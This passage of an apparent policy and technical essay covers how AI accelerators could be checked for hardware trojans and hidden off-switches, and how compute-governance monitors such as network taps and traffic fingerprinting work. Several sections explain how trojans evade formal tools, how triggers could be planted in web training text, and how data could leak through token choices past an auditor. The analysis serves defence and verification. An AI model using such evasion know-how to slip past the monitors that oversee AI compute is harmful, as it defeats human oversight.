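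Equivalence checking avoids the problem because it accepts any layout that implements the code, wherever the gates are. However, Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its hardware description among the problems that still need research, so we can't assume it already works for an entire accelerator.

### A licence checker with a second path to the disable line

Once only the code is left to search, formal proof is the verifier's strongest tool. The verifier states a rule that the design must obey, and software either proves that the design always obeys it or returns a counterexample. The result depends heavily on which rules the verifier chooses.

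The example is a licence checker, simplified from the one that Petrie (2025) described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The checker stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A licence with a valid signature raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. When it reaches zero, the checker switches on a disable line that stops the chip. The honest design is simply

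*disable* = (*allowance* = 0).

A dishonest designer adds a one-bit register called *hit*, which changes from 0 to 1 when a particular 128-bit value arrives in a message. The disable line becomes

*disable* = (*allowance* = 0) or (*hit* = 1).

The specification would probably require that the chip stops when the allowance runs out, and that only a signed licence can raise the allowance. The altered checker satisfies both rules but breaks a third, that the chip stops *only* when the allowance has run out. If the specification included that rule, the software would return a counterexample, such as an allowance of 500 and a *hit* of 1 with the disable line switched on. An engineer could then trace *hit* back to the circuit that sets it and read the secret value there.

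But the designer could have hidden the off-switch elsewhere. The same secret value might set the allowance to zero, and the declared circuit would then stop the chip as normal. Or it might stop the chip's clock without involving the licence checker.

| Rule | Trojan switches on the disable line | Trojan sets the allowance to zero | Trojan stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disable line is on when the allowance is zero | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
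| Only a signed licence raises the allowance | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| The disable line is on only when the allowance is zero | Broken | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| The allowance falls only by one per operation, or when the power goes off | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |

No rule about the licence checker can expose the trojan in the last column. The verifier would also need rules for the clock, the power supply, the reset signal and each of the many other things that can stop an accelerator.

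### Following information through the gates

Information-flow tracking requires less guessing about where a trojan might be. It can prove, for instance, that a secret never reaches a public output. According to CCC and SRC, such a proof doesn't need a full specification of what the design is supposed to do.

The software tags each bit it tracks, then works out which gates pass the tag on. Suppose a tagged bit enters an AND gate whose other input is an untagged 0. The gate outputs 0 whatever the tagged bit is, so no information gets through and the output has no tag. If the other input is 1, the output copies the tagged bit and takes its tag.

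This differs from comparing values, which can match even when no information flows between them. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, tried an earlier method that reported a leak whenever an output could equal a secret bit or its opposite. On a tiny standard circuit, the method reported a leak from an input that had no connection to the output, because the software had set the other inputs so that the two values matched.

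In the licence checker, the verifier would tag every incoming message and see whether the tags reach anything that can stop the chip. Some tags reach the disable line even in a design with no trojan, because a licence is a message and affects that line through the allowance. The verifier therefore has to permit that route by removing the tags at the allowance. Any tag that still reaches the disable line or the clock must have taken another route, which exposes the trojans in the first and third columns of the table. Tagging misses the trojan that resets the allowance, because it uses the permitted route, but the fourth rule catches it, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

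Nahiyan and colleagues describe the same weakness in encryption circuits. A key has to influence the encrypted output, so simple tracking cannot distinguish normal encryption from a trojan that leaks the key through that output. Scan chains cause a different problem, because in test mode a tag on one register spreads along the whole chain. A verifier could avoid this by examining only normal mode, but some trojans act in test mode.

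Their own method relies on software that factories use to generate tests. It treats a secret as a manufacturing fault and finds where the fault would become visible. They report that it accurately identified trojans in 18 designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected circuits. It also works after another company has added the test circuits.

Any such analysis starts from a list of what needs protection, and Hasan and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally compiled that list by hand. Tracking messages would also miss a trojan that receives none, such as a counter that needs only the clock to stop the chip after two years.

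### Triggers that outlast the proof

Many proof tools start with the chip as it is at power-on and examine a limited number of clock ticks, so they can miss a trojan that triggers later. Nahiyan and colleagues showed this with a Trust-Hub trojan that leaks an encryption key after four particular messages arrive in the right order. A commercial tool found it easily, but no longer found it after they added a 20-bit counter that delayed the leak until about a million ticks after the fourth message. At a billion ticks a second, the delay would be about a thousandth of a second. The counter added only 0.4 per cent to the area.

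Resetting the chip regularly had been proposed as a way to stop a slow trigger before it could finish. Nahiyan and colleagues defeated this remedy by building the trigger from registers that keep their contents through a reset. Such registers are common enough not to attract attention.

A better solution is to let the solver start from any state, so that it can assume *hit* is already 1 without having to find how it got there. This matters even more if the hidden trigger is a message signed with a second key, since a solver that started from power-on would have to forge the signature. However, the solver may also choose states that the chip can never reach, and these produce false alarms.

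Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) built on this idea in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*. Their software compares two copies of the same design that start in different states and then receive identical inputs. If the design contains a trojan with a memory, the solver can choose starting states in which the trojan has triggered in one copy and is dormant in the other. The copies then behave differently, which leads the engineer to the payload. The verifier needs neither a golden reference nor a specification. A final check looks for registers and outputs that the inputs never affect, since a trojan that only counts clock ticks might be among them.

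The method found the trojans in all 28 infected encryption designs tested, and each proof took one to three seconds on a desktop processor. After the trojans were removed from three of the designs, the method proved the cleaned versions free of this kind of trojan, with only two false alarms. The result is impressive, though encryption circuits are small and Trust-Hub's trojans are well known.

The method works because the designs are "non-interfering", meaning that each result depends only on its own input and not on earlier ones. This is probably true of a multiplier in an accelerator, but not of a licence checker, because two trojan-free copies with different allowances should behave differently. The engineer could tell the software to assume equal allowances, which would expose *hit* but might miss a trojan hidden in the allowance itself. The method also misses trojans without memory,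 because if a single input value triggers one immediately, both copies misbehave in the same way. Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors, which accelerators also contain, to future work.

### Searching for logic that tests never exercise

A trojan has to stay inactive during tests, so the verifier could look for circuitry that the tests never use. Hicks, King and others proposed this method, called unused circuit identification, in 2010, two years after King helped build the malicious processor. It runs the designer's tests and flags any logic that doesn't affect the results. According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), the accompanying BlueChip system then replaces the suspicious circuits.

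In the licence checker, *hit* would stay at 0 throughout the tests, so the search would flag it. The search would also flag legitimate circuits for rare events that nobody had thought to test. More seriously, researchers soon showed that a designer who knows the method can evade it by building a trojan whose logic affects some test results without the trojan firing during those tests.

Later methods look for other signs of a trigger. VeriTrust searches for signals that the chip's normal functions do not need. FANCI measures how strongly each wire influences the result, because a trigger's inputs almost never affect it. In a circuit that compares 128 bits at once, changing one bit affects the result only if the other 127 already match, so its influence is one in 2¹²⁷, which is easy to spot. But if the trojan compares one byte at a time over 16 clock ticks, each bit affects its own comparison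 in one case out of 128, which looks ordinary. DeTrust, a trojan design, spreads its trigger over several ticks in this way, and Nahiyan and colleagues report that it evades both methods.

These searches are cheap and worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence against a designer who has read about them.

### Language models and the choice of rules

Most of the expert work in a formal proof goes into deciding what to prove, and language models can help with this. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a workflow based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Engineers narrow the search to the parts of the chip that matter for security. The model then suggests possible bugs and writes a rule for each, which conventional simulation or proof tools can test.

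*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) automates more of the process. A language model derives rules from the specification, and free software tries to prove them. If a proof fails, the model receives the counterexample and revises the code. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the system runs out of attempts. A foreign verifier would want the counterexample more than the repair. The free tools could also matter, because commercial ones are expensive and have restrictive licences. A state that distrusts American chips may also not want to depend on American software to check them.

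A missing rule is more dangerous than a bad one, which only wastes an engineer's time when its proof fails. A model given only the specification of the licence checker could easily produce the first two rules in the table and none of the others. It would make sense to have the model list every circumstance in which the chip could stop, and then to try to prove that there are no others.

Simple rules can still beat a trained model at finding familiar trojans. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) tested handwritten rules on netlists from a 2025 contest run by Cadence, a maker of design software. The rules were written to recognise the shape of each of the contest's ten types of trojan. One type stores the last value it received and forces a reset when one particular value follows another, much like the hidden path in the licence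 checker. On infected designs the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3, better than the contest's top five teams and a small language model trained for comparison. The rules processed all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute.

However, the rules are based on types of trojan that the researchers had already seen, and a designer could invent a new type. The rules might also flag honest governance logic. The rule for forced resets matches a group of registers that feeds a comparison, which feeds a single register controlling a reset. Nader Tehrani and colleagues consider this pattern rare in clean designs, but an honest licence checker could look much the same if it compares a stored number with an incoming one to determine whether the chip may run.

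The review *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of the vulnerabilities flagged by one recent classifier were real. It also notes a lack of language-model tools for packages that combine several dies, as Blackwell does. A trigger in one die and a payload in another could each look harmless to a tool that examined the dies separately.

### Open-source roots of trust

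A designer could make verification easier by using an open-source root of trust. Experts around the world can examine its code, and each verifier can run proofs on it without needing anything from the designer. The best-known example is OpenTitan, a design from Google that includes encryption circuits, secure start-up, key management and a small processor.

Researchers also use such designs to test automated tools. *AttackonCTF* (2026) evaluates language-model detectors on versions of OpenTitan with 50 planted vulnerabilities in 26 of its modules. It measures the share of the vulnerabilities that a detector finds and the share of its reports that are correct. Measuring both is good practice because a detector could find every vulnerability by flagging all the code. *Mjolnir* (2026) uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in a root of trust's firmware and hardware code.

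Publishing the design solves only part of the problem. Bellemare lists six things that users of a secure chip currently have to take on trust:

- the design is as secure as its maker claims;
- the factory followed the design;
- nobody copied the root key during manufacture;
- nobody with the chip in hand can cheaply extract the key;
- the chip's computations do not leak secrets;
- nobody can forge its attestations.

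An open design lets outsiders check the first of these directly. It helps with some of the others, because inspectors know what to look for, but it provides no evidence about who has a copy of the key.

The published root of trust may also be the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. An accelerator could contain a perfect copy of OpenTitan that signs messages and answers challenges, while a second, secret controller decides what the chip does. A verifier with the full design could rule this out by proving that no firmware can run unless the root of trust has approved it, and that no other circuit can stop the chip or change its firmware. The first proof would fail if the root of trust could be bypassed, and the second would fail if there were a secret controller. Both proofs concern the whole accelerator, so publishing only the root of trust isn't enough.

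NVIDIA's current chips would make these rules harder to prove. According to Baker and colleagues, the chips lack a module devoted solely to security and instead use a processor with broader duties. The security experts they interviewed often said a dedicated module would be better, since a simpler circuit is easier to secure. A simpler circuit would also be easier for a suspicious buyer to check.

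### Firmware and the keys that sign it

Whoever holds the firmware signing key can add an off-switch to a chip even after its circuits have passed every check. Accelerators can already shut themselves down for legitimate reasons, such as overheating. If firmware controls the temperature limit, an update could make the chip shut down at room temperature whenever a licence is missing. CCC and SRC called firmware a particularly unprotected route for attackers because it is obscure and controls much of the hardware with few checks.

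The designer normally holds the key. Bellemare quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who asks what happens if a government secretly orders a company to turn a computer's protected controller against the owner. For a foreign buyer of American chips, this threat is much the same as that of a hardware trojan, except that the attacker needs only a signature and can choose when to act.

Key revocation could take this power away. The chip would permanently record, perhaps by blowing a fuse, that it no longer accepts the designer's key, and would then accept only firmware signed with a new one. Baker and colleagues suggest that this could transfer the authority to approve firmware from the designer to a chosen verifier. They note that revocation is already common in cryptographic systems, although it is unclear whether any AI accelerator lets a customer use it this way.

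It is difficult to decide who should hold the new key. If the buyer alone holds it, the buyer can remove any governance logic in the firmware. If a foreign regulator holds it, the buyer still has to rely on a party it has reason to distrust. The chip could require both signatures, so that neither side could change the firmware alone, but then either side could block an urgent repair. Such repairs would be needed fairly often. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust.

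Revocation also depends on the chip having no hidden keys. A designer could hide a second public key in the silicon, and the chip would still accept firmware signed with the matching private key after a revocation. A verifier would therefore have to prove that no firmware runs without a signature that matches a listed key, and that no keys can be added to the list.

Attestation also needs reference values from someone other than the designer. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier and the chip's owner create these values together by emulating a correct start-up on a system that protects both sides' secrets. The buyer would then know that the firmware was the version it had approved, but would still have to read that version.

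### Thousands of embedded off-switches

Petrie designed his off-switch to resist removal by the chip's owner. It would have thousands of security blocks, each of which would perform an essential task, such as addition or data routing, only while it had a positive allowance. To remove the off-switch, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The same redundancy that hinders the owner makes sabotage easier. Petrie notes that if any part of the chip is broken, the whole computation goes wrong. A saboteur who wants to stop the chip may therefore need to corrupt only one of the 10,000 blocks, and could hide the trigger in any of them.

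One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody can exploit the blocks to stop legitimate work or steal data, and he recommends auditing the final design and imaging sample chips. But several features that protect the blocks from the owner would make those checks harder. He suggests placing the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that tampering risks breaking the chip, and putting some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layers of memory stacks. He also recommends using several kinds of block with different cryptography, and perhaps several layouts of the same block.

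Some of these features make more work for the verifier than others. If 10,000 blocks share the same code, software can prove once that the code follows the rules and then check how each copy connects to its surroundings. Varying the layout adds little to this work, because equivalence checking does not depend on where the gates are. It would add more to microscope inspection, because inspectors could no longer compare every block with one standard picture. Each different kind of cryptography would need its own proof.

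Petrie's main design makes its public keys easier to inspect, because they are part of the circuit and so are the same in every chip made from the same masks. Its blocks store no secret. Some of his alternative blocks instead hold secret values that the factory writes after the circuits are complete. An inspector could not read those values from the layout, and examining a sample of chips would not reveal the values in the others.

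The random numbers are another weak point. Each block sends one out when it requests a licence, and Petrie estimates that a chip would export about 10 kilobytes this way. He acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may worry about stolen data. If the generator were compromised, 10 kilobytes could carry more than 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each, and well-encrypted data look like random numbers. A verifier would have to prove that only the generator can influence the numbers, and then examine the generator, whose integrity can be difficult to verify, according to Petrie. He suggests using counters in some blocks instead. A counter is predictable, so the owner could check every request before it left the data centre.

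Petrie earlier proposed a firmware licence check that would use the chip's existing security hardware. He considers that version more vulnerable to physical attack because it has single points of failure, but that also means a buyer would have far less to examine.

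## Arrangements that do not depend on trusting the AI chip

A buyer who distrusts the designer will rarely get the files such proofs need, and could miss a well-hidden trojan even with them. The buyer can instead assume the accelerator contains a trojan and limit what the trojan could do. A trojan can corrupt the chip's answers, leak data or stop the chip, and most of the arrangements below work against only one or two of these.

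### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

Checking an answer can take much less work than computing it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and returns the product *C*. This takes about 10¹² multiplications. A trusted processor then picks a list of 10,000 random numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1 in *p*. A trojan cannot prepare for the test, because the chip has to return *C* before the processor picks *r*.

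In 2016 Wahby, Howald and colleagues, in *Verifiable ASICs*, used random questions in a similar way to check longer computations. In their system, Zebra, an untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, and a trusted factory makes a slower one, the verifier. (An ordinary processor made before trojans became a concern could also be the verifier.) The two chips work through these steps:

1. The verifier sends the input. Both sides have already agreed on the computation, written as layers of additions and multiplications.
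2. The prover returns the output and claims that it is correct.
3. The verifier asks random questions that reduce this claim to a claim about the layer before. The prover's answers have to be consistent with one another.
4. The chips repeat this layer by layer until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can check for itself.

If the output is wrong, the verifier accepts it with a probability below

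(log₂*y* + 5*d* log₂*G*)/*p*

where *y* is the number of outputs, *d* the number of layers and *G* the number of operations in each layer. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, with *p* equal to 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in a thousand trillion. The bound holds whatever the prover does, so it makes no difference who added the trojan or what triggers it. NYU's *Hardware Security*, a page from a co-author's research group, calls this the first provably secure defence against trojans. The claim is reasonable for trojans that change the chip's output, which are the only ones the method is meant to detect.

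Producing a proof takes far more work than producing the answer. Wahby and colleagues compared the resources used by Zebra's two chips with those used by a trusted chip that does the whole computation. Zebra used fewer resources only if the trusted factory was more than a decade behind the untrusted one, and only for computations with tens of thousands of suitable operations. With a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, it did two to three times better than the trusted chip on large versions of a standard mathematical transform. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than the fast chip would without any checks. These figures come from simulations and models, since nobody had manufactured the chips.

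Zebra also needed a trusted party to prepare data for the verifier in advance and deliver it on hard drives. Wahby, Ji and colleagues later called this assumption "preposterous" in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*. With the preparation work included, their next system, Giraffe, breaks even when about 30 copies of the same computation run on different inputs. Accelerators often process inputs in batches of that size. However, both systems work best with whole-number arithmetic, while AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each operation.

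This approach would suit a state whose own factories are decades behind. A state that already trusts a modern processor would probably do better to run the computation on it. The proofs cannot stop a trojan that leaks data while giving correct answers, so Wahby and colleagues assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and suggest that this might require shielding and separate power supplies. A trojan that stops the chip is easy to notice, but the verifier cannot make the chip work again.

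### Proofs for language models

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of a complete language model. It converts the model to integer arithmetic so that the same input always gives the same output. The system is intended for users who distrust a cloud company, but the proof's validity does not depend on the hardware that produced it. An owner could therefore generate proofs on the suspect accelerators and check them on an old processor.

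Sable took 92.5 seconds on one Blackwell accelerator to prove a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. Checking the 92.5-second proof took 19 seconds on a single core of an ordinary processor. Repeating the computation on that core would take about an hour and a half, assuming it performs 50 billion operations a second.

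The conversion to integers also makes the model slightly less accurate. Solberg found that the integer model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Few owners would accept a fortyfold increase in computing costs, though many could accept this loss of accuracy.

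An owner could prove only a random sample of the answers. Proving one in 50 would roughly double the computing required. By the same formula as for sampling a shipment, 299 proofs would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a trojan that corrupts 1 per cent of answers. The owner would have to choose the sample after the chip had answered, because otherwise the trojan could stay dormant whenever a proof was due. Sampling would be of little use against a trojan that corrupts the answer to one important question.

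Proving that a training run was carried out correctly is much harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a proof of one fine-tuning step, a small update to an existing model, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 100-day training run on the same chips would take more than 270 years. They also describe a proof that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. This takes less computation, and the amount does not depend on the length of the training run. It could reveal damage from a trojan that made the model generally worse, but probably not from one that changed only its responses to a few inputs the auditor did not try.

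### Running the same work on chips from different suppliers

Comparing the outputs of two accelerators from different suppliers is cheaper than producing proofs. Both chips receive the same model, data and random seed, and a trusted computer checks whether their outputs match. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which chip is at fault. A third chip allows a majority vote. The owner pays for two or three times as much hardware, or less if the second chip repeats only a sample of the work.

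A trusted computer can also settle disagreements between two accelerators without a third. Each accelerator records a hash of its results after every step, a short string of bits that in practice changes whenever the data do. The computer finds the first step where the hashes differ by halving the search range with each comparison, so a million steps need about 20 comparisons. It then has to repeat only that step. According to Xia and colleagues, schemes of this kind need only one honest provider among several.

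Two chips without trojans can also disagree. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Chips from different suppliers may add long lists of numbers in different orders, and Solberg notes that a single changed token affects every later one. The owner could allow small differences, but a trojan could then make small changes undetected. Running an integer model like Sable's on both chips would avoid this problem without the overhead of a proof.

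The comparison fails if both chips contain trojans that produce the same wrong answer. Wahby and colleagues considered collusion a distinct possibility because so few foundries can make advanced chips. Two brands may also share a foundry, design software or purchased circuit blocks, so one saboteur could tamper with both. A state that suspects the US government would gain little by pairing two American designs and would do better to pair an American accelerator with a Chinese one. It need not trust either country, as long as the two would not cooperate on a trojan.

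Comparing outputs does not prevent leaks, and it increases the risk of them because a second supplier's chips handle the same data. But having two suppliers does limit the damage from a hidden off-switch, since the owner still has the other supplier's chips if all of one supplier's stop.

### Isolating the chip

A trojan that waits for a remote signal cannot act if the signal never reaches the chip. In an isolated data centre, the accelerators have no connection to the internet, and staff check data and firmware before bringing them in on storage devices. The owner monitors what enters and leaves the data centre and does not need to know what is inside the chip.

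This protection is relatively cheap for a military laboratory but would put most cloud companies out of business. The owner also loses automatic updates, and neither location checks nor attestation through the manufacturer's servers would work.

Isolation also makes it much harder for a trojan to send data out, but a trojan triggered by a timer would still work. If the owner switched on every accelerator on the same day, they could all stop together two years later. Unless the timers keep their count through a restart, restarting the chips on different dates would spread out the failures, and the first few would serve as a warning.

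A trigger can also arrive in the data, because much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Before training, software converts the text into numbers, one for each token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each number carries up to 17.6 bits, so a phrase of eight tokens could contain a 128-bit trigger value. The saboteur would have to predict which number each token gets, which is easy if the owner uses a published vocabulary. However, the saboteur could not choose when the phrase reached the chip.

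Wahby and colleagues discuss an earlier defence by Waksman and Sethumadhavan that combines regular restarts with encrypted inputs, which would hide trigger values. However, working on encrypted data can take far more computation, and a trojan could respond to a sensor that measures the chip's age rather than to a timer. A precaution that needs less computation might be to number the tokens at random and keep the numbering secret. That would hide a particular value, but a trigger could still respond to an unusual pattern of repeated tokens.

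### Moving governance logic out of the accelerator

Isolation and duplicate chips protect the owner, but a government needs other mechanisms to verify how the owner uses the chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that governance mechanisms could also sit outside the accelerator, in the network cards or switches that handle the data accelerators exchange.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in a series of reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers designs built into new accelerators and designs retrofitted to existing hardware, including one that adapts the network card.

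An essay from IFP, an American think tank, describes the main parts. A small "guarantee processor" checks claims about how the owner uses the accelerator, such as how much computing went into training a model. An interlock places this processor in the path of the accelerator's data, so it can check the data without relying on the rest of the hardware. An enclosure detects tampering and responds by erasing any secrets and disabling the chip. The processor also accepts firmware updates, so the rules can change after the sale.

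A foreign buyer may find some of these parts as worrying as a trojan, especially the enclosure's off-switch and the updatable firmware. The IFP version would add the new parts directly to AI chips, so the buyer would again have to inspect an advanced package. A retrofitted version would be easier to examine on its own. IFP proposes an open design that independent experts could check, and estimates that a three-year programme costing around $30 million could make enough progress for industry to take over. That budget would cover a prototype but not the cost of equipping a data centre.

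Baker and colleagues count FlexHEGs among network taps, devices that copy the data passing between accelerators. An analysis system compares this data with the owner's account of the work. Some taps could be added to existing machines, but the strongest versions would require new hardware beside the chip. The analysis would also need a small, secure cluster that both sides trusted.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

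In many proposals, both sides have to trust the same tap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip when the adversary is highly capable. Their design records all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that an auditor can later check whether the operator has declared the work behind it. It works as follows:

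1. The operator and the auditor each supply a random-number generator. Each generator commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable if either side is honest.
2. A component called the active warden writes these random numbers into parts of each data packet that the sender could otherwise use for hidden messages, such as the port number. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to hide a message in their timing.
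3. A hash processor calculates a hash of the packets' contents and sends it to the auditor. A separate component controlled by the operator adjusts the timing of the hashes, for the same reason.
4. The auditor later selects some of the hashes. The operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash. The auditor does not see the data.

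Each side uses passive optical splitters to watch the parts it does not control. A splitter divides the light in a fibre to send a copy of the signal down a second fibre, and it has no processor in which to hide a trojan. The operator can therefore confirm that the auditor receives only the correct hashes, and both sides can check that the warden used the agreed random numbers.

For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the auditor would have to store at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. Drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet and that nobody compresses the data. The auditor needs to check only a sample of the records. If the operator has misreported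 0.1 per cent of them, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's own replies. Because floating-point results vary slightly, the secure facility has to tolerate small differences when it repeats a computation. Someone could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. One accelerator producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than two seconds, though the trojan would have to influence the choice of tokens and an accomplice would have to receive the replies.

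Exact repetition would close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues say that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. But an auditor who repeats the work on the same model of accelerator may reproduce the trojan's effects, in which case the hashes would still match. Emulating the accelerator in software on a trusted processor would be a better test for trojans, but this is still a research problem because existing simulations cover only individual arithmetic units.

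The design also does not restrict hidden signals coming into the data centre, so a customer could still send a trigger in an ordinary prompt. It depends on physical monitoring to rule out other routes, such as radio signals, power lines and heat. Because the device monitors only the outside connections, it can make undeclared results hard to send out but cannot directly prevent undeclared work inside the data centre.

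Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device in hardware. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, compared with 100 gigabits on a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. Others have already built the main components to run at such speeds, which makes the gap less serious. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device will face a harder test when specialists try to get hidden data past it.

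### What inspectors can learn from a separate device

A separate device, such as a network tap, is easier to inspect mainly because it does little. It may only have to copy packets, calculate hashes and compare numbers, so inspectors can write a fairly complete specification and prove that the design follows it. The device can also use an older manufacturing process with larger features. Imaging a small security block takes days instead of years, and a tap could be similarly small. If inspectors find a problem, the owner can replace the tap without replacing the accelerators.

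Cankaya and colleagues suggest building the warden from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). They estimate that a $4,000 FPGA could hash about 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its logic. Since the customer loads the circuit after manufacture, a saboteur at the factory cannot plan a trojan around it in advance. But the chip may still have undeclared functions of its own, as the ProASIC3 did. A trojan in the warden could also cut the data centre's connection to the outside world, but the accelerators would keep running and the owner could replace the warden.

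Separate devices also address part of the critics' objection to mandates. If the governance logic is in a tap, the accelerator doesn't need a declared off-switch that could help conceal a hidden one.

But a tap records only the data that leave the chip. A dormant trojan sends nothing, and work that stays inside one accelerator may leave no trace on the network. Even when the tap captures everything, working out what the chips computed is difficult, and Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research. They also propose measuring power use with sensors and comparing it with the amount expected from the declared work. This might reveal a large undeclared training run but would not detect a trigger that uses half a microwatt.

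## What chip buyers and foreign states could confirm

Isolation and network taps limit what a trojan can do, but they do not show whether an accelerator contains one. Finding out requires sample chips, a good laboratory, the designer's files and enough leverage to get them. An ordinary company has very little of this, while inspectors working under a treaty might have all of it. A state also needs stronger evidence than a company, which can buy chips despite some doubt. If a state restrains its own AI programme because it trusts reports from a rival's chips, it could lose far more by being wrong.

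### What a complete check would involve

Baker and colleagues give a detailed account of what a state would have to do before relying on verification mechanisms built into AI chips. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, though it draws on 18 expert interviews as well as the literature. For each layer, from the circuits up through the firmware to the operating system, they set out four steps:

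1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design.
2. The verifier confirms that the real chip or program follows the disclosed design.
3. Experts test the design for weaknesses, using formal proof where it is simple enough and otherwise trying to break in.
4. Somebody repairs what the experts find, or the verifier stops relying on the faulty part.

The software on a machine that only verifies AI work may be easier to check than Linux, because the machine needs much less than Linux provides. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A hypervisor, the program that keeps different users' software apart on a shared machine, can have just tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

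Flaws in circuits are much harder to fix, because a firmware update can work around only some of them. For the others, the owner has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier who found a serious flaw would be under great pressure to call it minor.

Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved" security challenges, partly because of the industry's record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. Academics they interviewed said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and NVIDIA had no program that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Stronger security can also slow a chip down or delay its release. However, publicly known ways of bypassing an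 iPhone's secure start-up now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

These examples concern accidental flaws. But if a manufacturer with all the files overlooks flaws that nobody tried to hide, an outside inspector will probably overlook some trojans that a saboteur hid carefully.

Baker and colleagues still think that states could "perhaps" overcome the difficulties with extensive disclosure and hardware inspection. They expect that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have unrepairable design flaws that a cheating state could exploit. Their "perhaps" seems about right for a root of trust, which is small enough to image in weeks and simple enough for formal proofs, but it is too hopeful for a whole accelerator, where a hidden off-switch could sit beside almost any essential circuit.

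### What companies could establish

The table shows what five parties could establish about an accelerator designed in the United States. "With effort" applies to the root of trust and the circuits it controls. On the public evidence, no outsider can yet confirm the contents of a whole accelerator.

| Party | The design contains only what the designer declared | The chip matches the design | The installed chip and firmware are the ones checked |
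|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Not at all | Not at all | Partly today, if it trusts the designer |
| Large cloud provider | With effort, if the designer opens its files | With effort, if it has the layout | Mostly today, if it trusts the designer's firmware |
| Allied state | With effort, if the designer and the US government agree | With effort, if it has the layout | Mostly today, if it trusts the designer's firmware |
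| Rival state | Not at all | Not at all without the layout | Chips today; firmware not at all |
| Treaty inspectorate | With effort, if the treaty requires disclosure | With effort, if the treaty requires disclosure | Chips today; firmware with effort |

An ordinary company might buy a few hundred accelerators through a server maker. It can read the published documentation but doesn't have the chip's layout, so a laboratory that delayered one of its chips would have nothing to compare the images with. Attestation helps a company that trusts NVIDIA but worries about a dishonest dealer, though it does little for one that distrusts NVIDIA.

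The company's best protection is probably to buy the same product as everyone else, because buyers with much better laboratories might find a trojan in the shared masks. This works only if someone inspects the chip and publishes the result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes consortia, modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses, through which smaller countries could share experts and equipment. Companies could also form a consortium, with hundreds of members paying for one thorough inspection, but it would still have to persuade the designer to provide the layout.

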